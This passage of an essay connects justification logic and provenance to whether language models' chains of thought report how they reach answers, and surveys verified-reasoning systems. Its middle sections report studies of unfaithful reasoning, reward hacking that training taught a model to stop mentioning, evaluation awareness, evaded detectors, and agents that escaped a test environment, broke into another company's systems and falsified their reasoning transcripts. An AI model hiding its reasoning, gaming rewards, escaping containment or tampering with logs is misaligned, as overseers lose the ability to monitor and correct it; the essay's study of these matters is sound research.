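r² + r² + rs = 2r² + rs

So there are three ways to derive the answer. Two use row r twice, and the third uses r and s once each. By the same calculation, the answer (f, e) has the annotation 2s² + rs.

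An older method recorded only the set of rows that contributed, which is {r, s} for both answers. But if row r turns out to be wrong, (d, e) has no support left, while (f, e) still follows from s alone. Setting r to 0 in the annotations shows this, because the first becomes 0 and the second becomes 2s². This is the same test as withdrawing the temperature log in the clinic. Setting each letter to the number of copies of its row gives the number of copies of each answer. If the table contains five copies of row r and one of row s, the result contains 2·5² + 5·1 = 55 copies of (d, e). Green and colleagues prove that one can always compute the annotation with letters first and put in the values afterwards.

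A justification term for (d, e) would look similar. Let r and s be reasons for accepting those two rows, and let j₁ and j₂ be reasons for the two parts of the query, taken as implications. The term is

(j₁·r)·r + (j₂·r)·r + (j₂·r)·s

It has the same three parts as the annotation, but it also shows which part of the query each derivation used. In the last product, it shows that r supplied both entries and s only the match. The annotation loses these roles because rs equals sr, and its term 2r² merges two derivations that used different parts of the query.

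The annotation records alternative derivations more reliably than an LP term does. Every product in it is a derivation of the answer, and every derivation is included, whereas a sum in LP can include a part that supports nothing. The list of products can be long, though. Multiplying out the museum's term T in the same way would give 4,096 products.

Queries that refer to their own results can have infinitely many derivations. For example, a path through a network can go round a loop any number of times. In such cases, Green and colleagues use infinite series instead of finite sums. They give algorithms for deciding whether an answer's annotation is finite and for counting the derivations that use a particular combination of rows.

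The overhead of provenance appears manageable in practice. Gatterbauer, in *Principles of scalable data management*, quotes a 2017 talk in which Tannen put it at about 30% in a system called ORCHESTRA.

### Calculating with reasons

Baur and Studer brought this method back into justification logic. In *Semirings of Evidence*, reasons obey most of the rules of school algebra. One can regroup sums and products, swap the parts of a sum and multiply out brackets, but one can't swap the parts of a product or subtract. Such a structure is called a semiring. A term such as z·(y·x)+w becomes a formula in which one can substitute values for the reasons.

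Suppose the clinic trusts its rules completely (1), the leaflet at 0.8, the temperature log at 0.9 and the receptionist's phone call at 0.6. If we read the product as multiplication and the sum as the larger of its two values, the term has a trust value of 0.72, which comes from the argument about the freezer. The same term gives the checking time if we read the product as addition and the sum as the smaller of its two values. If the rules take 3 minutes to check, the leaflet 5, the log 2 and the phone call 1, the result is 1 minute, because the phone call is quicker to check than the freezer argument.

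In this logic, s+t is a reason for A only if s and t both are. Baur and Studer chose this reading for uncertain evidence, where two reasons support a claim better than one. It rules out the useless summands that LP allows, but it can't express that one of two reasons works and nobody knows which.

Allowing products to be regrouped makes z·(y·x) equal to (z·y)·x, although only the first matches the clinic's argument. The trace then keeps the premises and their order but loses the tree of steps.

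### Who writes the log?

In an audited unit, the evaluator, not the programmer, writes the trail, adding an entry as it takes each step. The program can read the trail but not edit it. The trail is true because the evaluator writes it while computing, so anyone who relies on it has to trust the evaluator. A query engine computes its annotations alongside its answers in the same way.

Checking the finished log can't replace that trust, because the check shows only that the program could have run this way, not that it did. The typing rules verify that a trail leads from the original code to the current code by permitted steps, which exposes an impossible step or a wrong destination. But the careless evaluator's log, with q copied and in the wrong place, would pass if one supplied the argument's original code, because it starts and ends correctly and each step is permitted.

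The log is also only as detailed as the evaluator's steps. In Ricciotti and Cheney's calculus, a program that reads its trail can detect that a β step happened but can't inspect the entry, so it can't undo the step to find out which input a part of the result came from. They suggest letting programs inspect these entries as the next extension. A built-in operation that the evaluator treats as one step leaves one entry, however much happens inside it. The same is true of an AI system that logs each call to a language model.

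## Does the reasoning that language models write match how they reach their answers?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network computes a probability for each possible next token from all the text so far. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before they answer, but the same loop produces both the chain of thought and the answer. No evaluator writes the chain of thought, though it may look like an audited unit's trail, and no rule ties the sentence "today is Sunday" to a computation that used the calendar.

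The network takes in both the prompt and the chain of thought before it produces the answer, so the answer can depend on either. Suppose someone shows a model the calendar and the sign on the pharmacy's door, adds "I'm pretty sure it's closed", and asks whether the pharmacy is open. The model writes out the argument y·(a·x) in ordinary words and answers "closed". The argument is correct, but the model may have followed the user's remark, and might have answered "closed" even if the calendar had shown a Tuesday. A model can also misread the sign, reason from the misreading, and give a wrong answer that its written steps did produce.

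Whether the written steps are valid is therefore a separate question from whether they determined the answer. Anyone who understands the subject can check whether the steps are valid from the text alone, but finding out what determined the answer takes experiments on the model. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reports what determined the answer. According to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), they usually look for inconsistent behaviour instead of measuring faithfulness directly, because a network's internal mechanisms are hard to interpret.

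### Planting a hint

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint might be someone's opinion about the answer, or the answer itself in the question's metadata. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, so a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

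The experiment tests for a single influence, which the experimenters chose because it is easy to detect, so these figures don't mean that the models left out 75% or 61% of their reasoning. A model can also use a hint such as "the answer is C" without writing anything down, because doing so takes no intermediate steps. If the network can't complete a long calculation in one pass, the model does have to write down intermediate steps.

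Other hint experiments had somewhat more favorable results for reasoning models. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes one in which QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were much more faithful than models without reasoning training. But that experiment used only hints about the user's opinion and questions from a single exam.

Researchers can also test faithfulness without hints, by asking a model whether one river is longer than another and, in a separate conversation, asking the same question with the rivers swapped. If the model answers "yes" both times and gives an argument for each answer, something other than the arguments probably produced the answers, such as a tendency to say "yes". *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* uses question pairs like this on standard benchmarks. Reasoning models did better on this test too, but were "still not entirely faithful".

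### Changing the written steps

In a more direct experiment, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut a model's chain of thought short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, and then had the model answer from the altered text. This resembles withdrawing the freezer log in the clinic example. If the answer depended on a step, removing or falsifying that step should affect it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that models could still reach the correct answer after such changes.

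However, an unchanged answer could mean either that the model never used the step or that it corrected the mistake without writing that it had. The text looks the same in both cases. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* also reports Parcalabescu and Frank's more general objection that faithfulness tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works inside.

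Even an incomplete chain of thought can be useful evidence. In an earlier OpenAI study, *CoT Monitoring*, GPT-4o read a more advanced model's reasoning during coding tasks and looked for reward hacking, getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task. It caught far more reward hacking than a monitor that saw only the model's actions and outputs. A chain of thought that omits half of the model's reasons may still mention the shortcut, so researchers distinguish faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well a monitor can catch a system's misbehaviour.

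### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Monitoring of this kind works only as long as training doesn't teach the model to leave the shortcut out. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the chain of thought as well. It was a small run that didn't contribute to any product. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's safety report:

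| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the chain of thought | down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the model didn't mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the chains of thought would have concluded that the problem was disappearing. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and their number grew by 26%, as the suspicious features of the solutions did, then the shortcuts it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it discussed fell only from 89 to 80. In a comparable run with the chain of thought out of view, hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

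The model could improve its score under the penalty by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them, and training favours whichever is easier to learn. In justification logic, taking shortcuts without writing about them is like deleting x from z·(y·x) while still relying on the temperature log. Google gives the run as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

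### Reasoning that no longer reaches the page

Models may also write down less of their reasoning without any such penalty, because they can do more of it internally. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into its chain of thought. OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) points out that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the British institute's own pre-release tests, which indicate that several of the properties monitors rely on are weakening.

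This changes how one should read the older experiments. A model that needs its chain of thought to solve a hard problem must do at least some of its reasoning in that text. Once it can solve the problem without the text, what it writes may be a summary or a plausible reconstruction, or it may write nothing. Writing an argument after the network has already computed the answer is like running the realization algorithm on a finished theorem, which produces a correct reason that nobody used to reach the theorem.

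Agents can also tamper with the reasoning they write. In July 2026, AI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes the investigation by two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, which relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and on a message board. METR found that the agents had looked for ways to edit or delete their transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small, successful falsifications, and METR couldn't rule out having missed better ones.

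### Turning a trace into a graph

Checking whether the steps are valid is easier, but someone must first identify the steps. A long chain of thought mixes observations, guesses, restatements and inferences. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) convert it into a graph. Each node is one claim, such as "the cell at row 3 and column 4 is 9", and arrows lead from the premises of an inference to its conclusion. Their models solved 21 kinds of logic puzzle, so a program can compare each checkable claim with the puzzle. The arrows are less certain because a language model supplies them by applying the puzzle's rules. The researchers checked the arrows by hand.

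The part of the graph that leads to the solution is close to a justification term, because it contains the claims that contributed and how they fit together. The rest of the graph contains what a finished term omits, including dead ends and repeated checks. In one example, Qwen3 235B solved the same puzzle twice, once by a focused route and once with claims scattered in many directions. Both attempts reached the same answer, and the length of the text would not have shown the difference either.

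Berdoz and colleagues measure it as follows. Start with an equal amount of weight on every claim that has no premises. Let the weight flow along the arrows, dividing equally wherever several arrows leave a claim, and record how much passes through each claim. The entropy H measures how evenly this weight is spread. If the graph has V claims and a minimal statement of the solution has C, the efficiency is

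(log V − H) / (log V − log C)

For a trace with 100 claims and a 10-claim solution, the efficiency is 0 if the weight is spread evenly over all 100 and 1 if the weight is as concentrated as an even spread over 10. Traces with higher efficiency tended to contain a larger share of correct claims and to have their first mistake later. The extra length in longer traces was mostly checking.

The models did much worse on harder puzzles. GPT-5 solved 83.8% of the trivial ones, 58.1% of those of normal difficulty and 5.7% of the hardest, while its average output grew from about 4,150 tokens to 19,860. Kimi K2 produced over 61,000 tokens per puzzle at the hardest level and solved 1%. These models are from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. Berdoz and colleagues also allow for a case that matters however strong the model is, in which the chain of thought contains the correct solution but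 the model submits a different one.

### A correct verdict from a false step

In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026) tested newer models on 200 pairs of programs that behave the same way. They asked the models for a verdict with an argument in ordinary language, and separately for a proof that a program could check.

In one pair, both programs draw a row of pixels. For each pixel, they repeatedly update two numbers, x and y, which have to start at 0. The original program resets them after finishing a pixel, while the optimized program resets them when it starts the next one. Opus-5.5 correctly judged the programs equivalent, but its argument included the false claim that x and y are the same in both programs whenever the outer loop begins another round. In a run given by Wang and colleagues, the original program has (0, 0) at the start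 of the second round, while the optimized one still has (5, 0).

GPT-6.1-Sol's argument for the same pair of programs has a gap rather than a false statement. It uses induction over the pixels but never states how the two programs are related between the resets, which the induction requires. A reader can supply the missing relation, but only by distinguishing three cases (before the first pixel, between pixels and after the last) and rebuilding most of the proof. When Opus-5.5 had to write a checkable proof, it found these three cases itself. The false statement in its informal argument would have failed the check.

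In ordinary language, each of the five models gave the correct verdict at least 66% of the time across all tasks. Without feedback, the share of acceptable proofs ranged from 36% to 94%. Qwen3.8-27B correctly predicted both programs' outputs for more than 90% of the pairs but produced the fewest acceptable proofs. So neither a correct verdict nor an ability to trace a program step by step implies that a model can give a valid general argument.

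Models aren't reliable judges of their own steps either. Of 411 claims that an automatic solver had refuted, the models accepted 27, or 6.6%. Models can also connect true claims with a false inference. Among GPT-6-Luna's first attempts in which the solver confirmed every claim the model had assumed, Wang and colleagues found a wrong connecting step in 14.3%.

The proof format lets a model leave a claim underived if it marks the claim as an assumption, which is like a variable in a justification term. On 146 tasks, both GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Luna ended up with an accepted proof. Assumptions covered 6.61% of the program statements in GPT-6.1-Sol's proofs and 76.62% in GPT-6-Luna's, where the solver had to do most of the reasoning.

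### Naming the axioms

The clinic example used three premises, and nobody had to search for them. A realistic collection can be enormous. SNOMED CT, a medical terminology, has over 350,000 axioms. Yang, Chen and Sattler (2026), in *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs*, tested whether models can find the relevant ones, using 490 conclusions from SNOMED CT and two other collections. OWL is a standard language for such axioms. A model had to

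- name the axioms that the conclusion needs;
- reduce each to the part that matters;
- derive the conclusion step by step.

In this field, a "justification" is a set of axioms that implies the conclusion but would no longer do so if any axiom were removed. In the clinic example, the set is A, A→B and B→C. The term z·(y·x) also gives the order in which to combine them, which the third task requires. A derivation step counts as correct only if it follows from its premises and each premise is either a given axiom or the result of an earlier correct step.

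When Yang and colleagues mixed the needed axioms with irrelevant ones on similar subjects, the models' performance fell by up to 47%. Leaving out needed premises lowered it by up to 38%. Performance was about the same whether the axioms were in logical notation or ordinary English. The logical complexity of the derivation mattered more, and even the stronger models, such as GPT-o4-mini and Qwen3-32B, had trouble with conclusions that took more than a simple chain of "every A is a B" statements. The models tested are all fairly small or old by late-2026 standards, so the drops in performance are more informative than the overall level. The drops suggest that a model may cite a premise because it is on the right subject, even though the conclusion doesn't need it.

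Language models can also struggle with small logical steps. In *FOL-TRACES*, Lee, Liaw and Yogatama (2025) hid parts of simplifications that a program had verified. Five reasoning models reached only about 45.7% accuracy when filling in one hidden operation, and about 27% when supplying two steps.

All these tests evaluate only the text a model writes. The graph of a puzzle solution shows which claims support which others, and an accepted proof shows that two programs behave alike, but a model could have guessed the result before writing the solution or the proof.

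### Two meanings of "why?"

People disagree about what explanation someone should get when they ask why a model gave an answer. Some researchers want to know the mechanism inside the network. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes an early statement of this programme, in which Elhage and colleagues compare it to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. They hoped it would explain known safety problems and help people anticipate new ones.

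The hint experiments are the best argument for this position. A chain of thought can derive the answer flawlessly and still omit the hint that produced it. Someone who believes the text will then wrongly expect the model to give the same answer without the hint. If the model screens job applicants or runs software unsupervised, an unmentioned influence will keep affecting its decisions, however good its stated reasons are.

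On this view, a stated reason matches how the model reached its answer if something in the network represents that reason, changing this representation changes the answer accordingly, and no unstated factor has a comparable effect. A stricter version would require the whole path from the prompt to the answer, much like an evaluator's trail.

On the opposing view, someone who asks "why?" wants reasons that support the model's answer, and a list of activations (the numbers a network computes as it runs) doesn't provide them. Philosophers have made the same distinction about people. In *Intention* (1957), G. E. M. Anscombe characterized intentional actions as those to which the question "why?" applies, in the sense where the answer gives a reason for acting. If a patient asks why the clinic cancelled an appointment, the nurse can answer that the vaccine spoiled overnight, but a description of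 the nurse's brain wouldn't answer the question.

The best argument here is that causes explain mistakes just as well as correct answers. A complete record of a network's activations would show how it arrived at the answer "closed" whether or not the pharmacy was closed, so the record wouldn't help anyone decide whether to believe the answer. A derivation would, and anyone can check it without access to the model. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is a proof regardless of what happened inside Claude when it was written.

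Someone who holds this view can accept that a stated reason tracks the answer if the derivation is valid, its premises are acceptable, and the answer depends on it. If the temperature log turns out to belong to another freezer, the model should withdraw the conclusion or produce another reason.

That last condition is causal. Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. Russell's man would be an example if he defended his belief about the Prime Minister's name by citing Campbell Bannerman while still thinking of Balfour. His argument would be sound, but it wouldn't be why he held the belief. Davidson's point requires that the stated reason made the difference. One can test this without an account of neurons or activations, by changing a premise and observing the answer.

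Both sides can therefore agree on the experiment and still disagree about how much it proves. A checker can verify a proof however its author found it, so the derivation is enough to establish a theorem. It isn't enough to predict what the model will do next, because testing a few changed premises can't rule out every unstated influence.

### Looking inside the network

Interpretability research could rule out some of those influences. Henry describes an experiment from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 100 scenarios designed to elicit a harmful action, the model never took it, and in over 80% it wrote that it suspected a test. The researchers looked for patterns in the activations that might represent this suspicion. They found one by comparing the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" with those for "The following is a real scenario". They then weakened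 such patterns while the model ran.

The model mentioned tests less often, and with some patterns it took the harmful action in up to 8 or 9% of cases, although most settings stayed between 0 and 5%. Weakening random patterns had neither effect. So the suspicion the model had written down at least partly influenced its behaviour. Anthropic thinks that recognizing a test mainly reminded the model of its principles, and doesn't take the result as evidence of scheming. Even the highest rate was no higher than the previous model's, which was about 11%.

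This method needs a guess about what to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that works without such a guess. One language model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The researchers train the two together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, which favours descriptions that contain information about the activation. Used on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model apparently took a situation to be a test but didn't write that it did. The researchers confirmed their findings with other methods.

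Such a description is also text from a language model, and it too can be unfaithful. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward descriptions that are true or easy to understand, so it could leave a false sentence in place if the second model can still recover the activation.

Models might also learn to evade methods based on activations. Bailey and colleagues, whom Henry cites, made a detector of internal concepts miss everything it was supposed to find, but they needed access to the detector or control over the model's training. Henry still favours such detectors as one safeguard among several because they don't depend on what the model writes.

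Researchers disagree about how close they will get to a full account of the mechanism. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that most neurons are already understandable, even in models with trillions of parameters, and that the field misread early evidence of neurons with several unrelated functions. In an improved version of one older image model, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. But knowing what each neuron responds to doesn't yet show which neurons produced a particular answer, and Cammarata's company, Goodfire, has not yet fully audited its largest models.

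Two leading interpretability teams have turned to more modest aims. Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to methods that help with specific safety problems. Anthropic's team made a similar announcement on December 3, 2026. According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but efforts to translate its internal activity into words are making progress. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such translations, but its team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

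## Can an AI system be built so that its stated reasons are its derivation?

Developers can build a system around a neural network that releases an answer only together with a derivation, instead of searching the network for the reasons behind its answers. The language model proposes steps, and a small separate program, the checker, accepts or rejects them. If the checker accepts the whole derivation, the system publishes the conclusion. If not, the model can try again, and after too many failures the system abstains from answering.

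Suppose the clinic uses such a system to manage appointments. The model may propose cancelling today's appointments for any reason, good or bad, but the patients hear about it only if the checker accepts a term such as z·(y·x) for C. For that term to be the system's real reason, three links have to hold:

| Link | In the clinic | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Claim to formula | C means what the patients' message says | C covers only the morning |
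| Formula to derivation | z·(y·x) is a reason for C, given the premises | a step doesn't follow |
| Derivation to behaviour | the system cancels because of this derivation | the system cancels first and looks for a reason later |

The checker verifies only that the formula matches the derivation. It doesn't examine the patients' message or how the model works. It also accepts premises such as x:A without checking them, so a correct derivation can start from a broken thermometer's reading.

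### Questions about a table

Ren (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, presents EG-VAR, a system that answers questions about tables and proves its answers in Lean. It has four layers:

1. Tools. Ordinary programs look up cells, count rows and compute averages. The program that runs them attests each result, recording the query, the source and the answer. The language model can request a tool result but can't create one.
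2. Rules from data to claims. A tool can report that a certain row has "alabama" in the column "state". A question about Alabama needs a rule that this column names what the row describes. Ren calls such rules lifts, and each table has its own list.
3. The Lean kernel. It checks every proof and is the only part of the system that can label a claim as verified.
4. The language model. It requests tool results, chooses an answer and writes a proof.

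One example is the question of which state has the highest rate of HIV infection. A tool finds the row with the highest rate and reports that its "state" cell contains "alabama". A lift combines these two facts into the claim that Alabama has the highest rate. The goal in Lean is to provide a name with verified evidence that the named state has the highest rate, so any proof must contain a name. The system publishes the name from the accepted proof.

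The model can't add axioms, because the system inserts the model's text only into the body of a prepared proof. A separate script can list every axiom a finished proof used and compare the list with the permitted axioms. The system publishes answers without running this script first, but anyone with the files can run it later, without the model.

If a table has no lift for a given kind of claim, no proof exists and EG-VAR abstains. Abstaining can mean missing a correct answer. In one case, a model with the same tools but no proof requirement used a related operation and happened to be right, while EG-VAR gave no answer.

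### What the tests measured

Ren first tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 120 unambiguous questions from a public benchmark. With the formal goals prepared in advance, EG-VAR answered all 120 correctly. The same model answered 114 correctly (95.0%) with the same tools and 107 without tools.

The prepared goals account for part of this lead. One question asked "which time" had the weakest earthquake. The goal specified that the answer should be a date, but the model without a goal gave the time of day. Ren acknowledges that the goal's fixed reading, and not proof checking alone, made the difference there. In other cases the unassisted model filtered or combined the data incorrectly, such as by counting four parties with over 10% of the vote when there were three.

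The next test used tables that Ren had altered to contradict common knowledge. In one, Egypt had a population of 12 and Yemen 25,252,000. Sonnet looked up both numbers and still answered that Egypt had more people, in all three runs. It did the same when the question began with "According to the table below". Over two sets of 20 questions, Sonnet with tools followed the table 80% of the time when the changes were extreme and 90% when they were subtle. EG-VAR followed it every time, and so did Haiku 4.5, the weaker model, when it had tools.

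In a third test, the model also had to translate the original 120 questions into formal goals. Of Sonnet's answers, 84.2% were correct and 3.3% were wrong because the formula didn't match the question. The rest were answers based on another defensible reading, errors in the benchmark and cases with no answer. Ren gives a formalization error rate of 1.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, but ran it only on nine questions where Sonnet had failed, so the rate doesn't include any new mistakes it would have made on the other 111.

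All four wrong formulas had valid proofs. One question asked for the average prominence of mountains in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that are at least 3,000 metres high, but the formula left out the country. The model's notes listed a filter by country, so its account of its own translation was also false. The kernel could not detect the omission because it was given only the formula.

### The parts in justification logic

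Ren compares EG-VAR with justification logic only once, calling its evidence objects "operationally close to a justification term" and citing a 2008 paper by Artemov. The comparison extends further than Ren takes it:

| EG-VAR | Justification logic |
|---|---|
| an attested tool result | a variable x with its premise x:M |
| a lift | a constant c for an axiom scheme |
| the list of permitted axioms | the constant specification |
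| using a lift on evidence | application |

In the HIV example, let M be the statement about the highest value and its row, N the statement about the "state" cell, and G the claim about Alabama. The lift is a reason c for M→(N→G), and the two tool results are reasons x and y for M and N. The reason for G is then (c·x)·y. The lift works for any measured column and any name in the table, so c is schematic. Each lift has its own name, so the term shows which rule the proof used.

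EG-VAR also gives evidence one of four grades, from "verified" down to "speculative". A proof can lower a grade but never raise it, so a conclusion can't have a higher grade than its weakest premise. EG-VAR has no counterpart of factivity, and in this respect it resembles J more than JT. Claims about the world are separate from Lean's own propositions, and no rule turns evidence for such a claim into a Lean proof that it is true.

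Most of the terms are tiny. A single piece of evidence was enough for 105 of the 120 questions. When a tool computes an average over fifty rows, the whole computation is a single leaf of the term, just as a built-in operation is a single entry in an audited program's trail.

### An explanation written from the log

EG-VAR still lets the model search for the answer. But in *Moxia* (Bruno, 2026), a system that solves mathematical problems written in ordinary language, the model at most restates the problem in a fixed format. A conventional program then computes the answer and logs its steps, and another program turns the log into sentences.

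One problem is to count the ways seven people can sit around a table if no two of Pierre, Rosa and Thomas are neighbours. The model writes only the name of the problem type and "n=7 k=3". The solver seats the other four people in 6 ways, which leaves four gaps, and places the three in different gaps in 24 ways. The answer is 6·24 = 144, and the explanation describes exactly this argument. The program that writes the explanation has no access to the problem and doesn't use a language model, so it can't invent a more persuasive argument.

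In this design, the link from derivation to behaviour holds largely by construction, because a solver produces the answer and the network's hidden reasons matter only for the transcription. However, people had to write the solvers and decide what they log. Moxia has 5,741 problem types, each with its own solver, and it abstains if none of them fits. A solver can also be wrong even if its log is completely accurate. An early version gave 0 as the probability of rolling more than 4 with a die, because the solver didn't recognize the condition and defaulted to zero.

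| Problem set | Problems | Answered | Correct among answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 4,780 | 100% |
| SVAMP | 300 | 277 | 95.7% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1,100 | 84.5% |
| GSM-HARD | 1,319 | 921 | 68.4% |

Bruno designed the problem types using MATH itself, including its test problems, so the top row shows how much of that collection Moxia covers, not how well it would do on new problems. The other rows, which contain everyday word problems, are more informative. Their wrong answers come mainly from the transcription. If the model turns a story into the wrong equations, the solver still solves them correctly, and the explanation faithfully describes how it did so.

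Moxia can also export a Lean theorem for 3,142 of its correct MATH answers. When Bruno first compiled these theorems, seven failed. Two were false statements, even though the answers they accompanied were correct. One was missing a coefficient, and the other used a vector from the wrong place. Bruno repaired all seven. The failures show that code that exports a derivation can misreport it, even when no language model is involved.

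### Checking steps that a model has already written

Other systems leave the model's chain of thought as it is and try to check it afterwards. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that translates each written step into a logical formula. A solver tests whether the formula follows from what the system has already accepted. If it doesn't, a language model looks for a missing premise in the source document or in common sense. A step fails if it contradicts the accepted statements, if the model finds no suitable premise, or if the system can't translate it.

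In one example, Charlie was born in 2005, lives with a parent and applies for benefits in 2023. The chain of thought contains the step "Charlie is at most 18", which follows once the system adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. This premise would not support the step "Charlie is at most 15", but it would not contradict it either, because someone who is at most 18 may also be at most 15. Feng and colleagues mistakenly describe this as a contradiction. A solver can easily find this kind of small error, which is hard to see in prose.

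In *Typed Chain-of-Thought*, Perrier (2025) has GPT-5 write solutions to school arithmetic problems as typed operations, following the Curry–Howard correspondence. For a bush with 6 clusters of 20 raspberries and 67 single ones, the steps are 6×20 = 120 and 120+67 = 187. A program checks the operations and their units and looks for a path from the numbers in the question to the answer. This check is much weaker than a proof, because even the strict version accepts a solution if at least 80% of its steps meet their preconditions, and a well-typed solution can still use the wrong operations. The three numbers in the raspberry problem all have the type "count", so the type rules would also permit 6+20+67 = 93.

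Theoria, a third system of this kind, splits an answer into steps with a stated justification for each, but its judges are language models. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) tested it with open-weight models in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*

| Test | Material | Share that passed | Correct among those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | logic puzzles | 45.2% | 94.1% |
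| Feng and colleagues | biomedical questions | 25.3% | 84.3% |
| Feng and colleagues | tax law | 15.2% | 87.0% |
| Perrier, strict version | school arithmetic | 56.3% of questions, at least once | 91.6% of solutions |
| Gupta and colleagues | graduate science questions | 35.0% | 87.6% |
| Gupta and colleagues | competition mathematics | 21.1% | 94.7% |

Passing a check makes an answer more likely to be correct, sometimes only slightly. On the biomedical questions, 81.4% of all answers were correct, and the answers VeriCoT approved were correct about three percentage points more often. Three quarters of the questions got no verdict. The models tested are mostly small or older, and stronger ones would probably write more steps that pass.

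A failed check is often little evidence about the reasoning. In a diagnostic run of Theoria, 52 of 88 completed cases ended before any step reached a judge, because the system couldn't turn the answer into valid steps. A passed check doesn't guarantee that the argument is sound. An outside model accepted about two thirds of the science solutions that Theoria had certified, and in 25 of 105 it rejected the reasoning although the answer was correct. Nobody has established whether the judges or the outside model were right in those cases, which is the disadvantage of checking with language models instead of a kernel.

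Gupta and colleagues also compared the check with a simpler method. They had the model answer each science question eight times, which generated about as much text as one run of Theoria, and kept the answers with the most agreement. At the same coverage, 82.9% of these answers were correct, compared with 87.6% for Theoria. The difference was too small to be conclusive on 100 questions.

### When the formula isn't the claim

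All of these systems depend on translation, and a bad translation can hide the mistake that a checker is supposed to find. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) altered valid steps from mathematical solutions to make them invalid, then had eight systems translate both versions into Lean. A faithful translation of an invalid step is a false formula, so if Lean can prove the translation, the translator must have changed the meaning.

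In one example, the altered step involved the equation 3ˣ = 5. A translator called Kimina had correctly declared x a real number for the original step, but declared it a whole number for the altered one. No whole number satisfies the equation, so every conclusion follows from it, and the invalid step became provable.

Cornish and colleagues call this silent correction. All four specially trained translators did it often, and those that translated valid steps best were the most likely to do it. Four general-purpose models did it much less. A proof of a translated step is therefore weak evidence for the original step unless someone has tested how the translator handles mistakes. Even that test can't find every bad translation, because a translator that turned every valid step into 0=0 and every invalid one into 0=1 would pass.

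Translation can also make correct work look wrong. In user studies of *LeanSide* (2026), a system that checks ordinary-language proofs through Lean, experts judged 56 proofs fully correct. The system marked 11 of them as containing an error and 4 as incomplete.

Longer texts are harder to formalize, because later formulas have to use the same definitions as earlier ones. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), every model correctly formalized fewer than 26% of the items from a logic textbook within three attempts. For whole subsections, which contain fewer than three items on average, the success rates were below 10%. Those models date from around early 2026. Claude has since proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, but humans supplied the one-line statement of the theorem. Experts can check that one important line has the intended meaning, but they can't do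 this for every sentence that a chatbot writes.

### What would justification logic add to a proof assistant?

Lean already builds terms and checks them. Justification logic has three features that could still be useful to people who build such systems.

In justification logic, a user can negate t:F or put it inside an implication, which Lean doesn't allow for "t is a proof of F". For example, the clinic might have a policy that an unconfirmed phone call is no reason to cancel. Justification logic writes this as ¬w:C, which can be a premise in further derivations. The policy doesn't deny C, which may be true for another reason.

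Justification logic also distinguishes between two reasons for the same claim. Lean treats any two proofs of a proposition as equal, so if the phone call, w, and z·(y·x) are both proofs of C, nobody can tell them apart within Lean. EG-VAR avoids this by storing evidence as data instead of as proofs of propositions. Justification logic doesn't need this workaround, but its basic language can't express that one reason is better than another, or that a term contains x. Expressing either requires an extension, though a program can check whether a term contains x by searching it.

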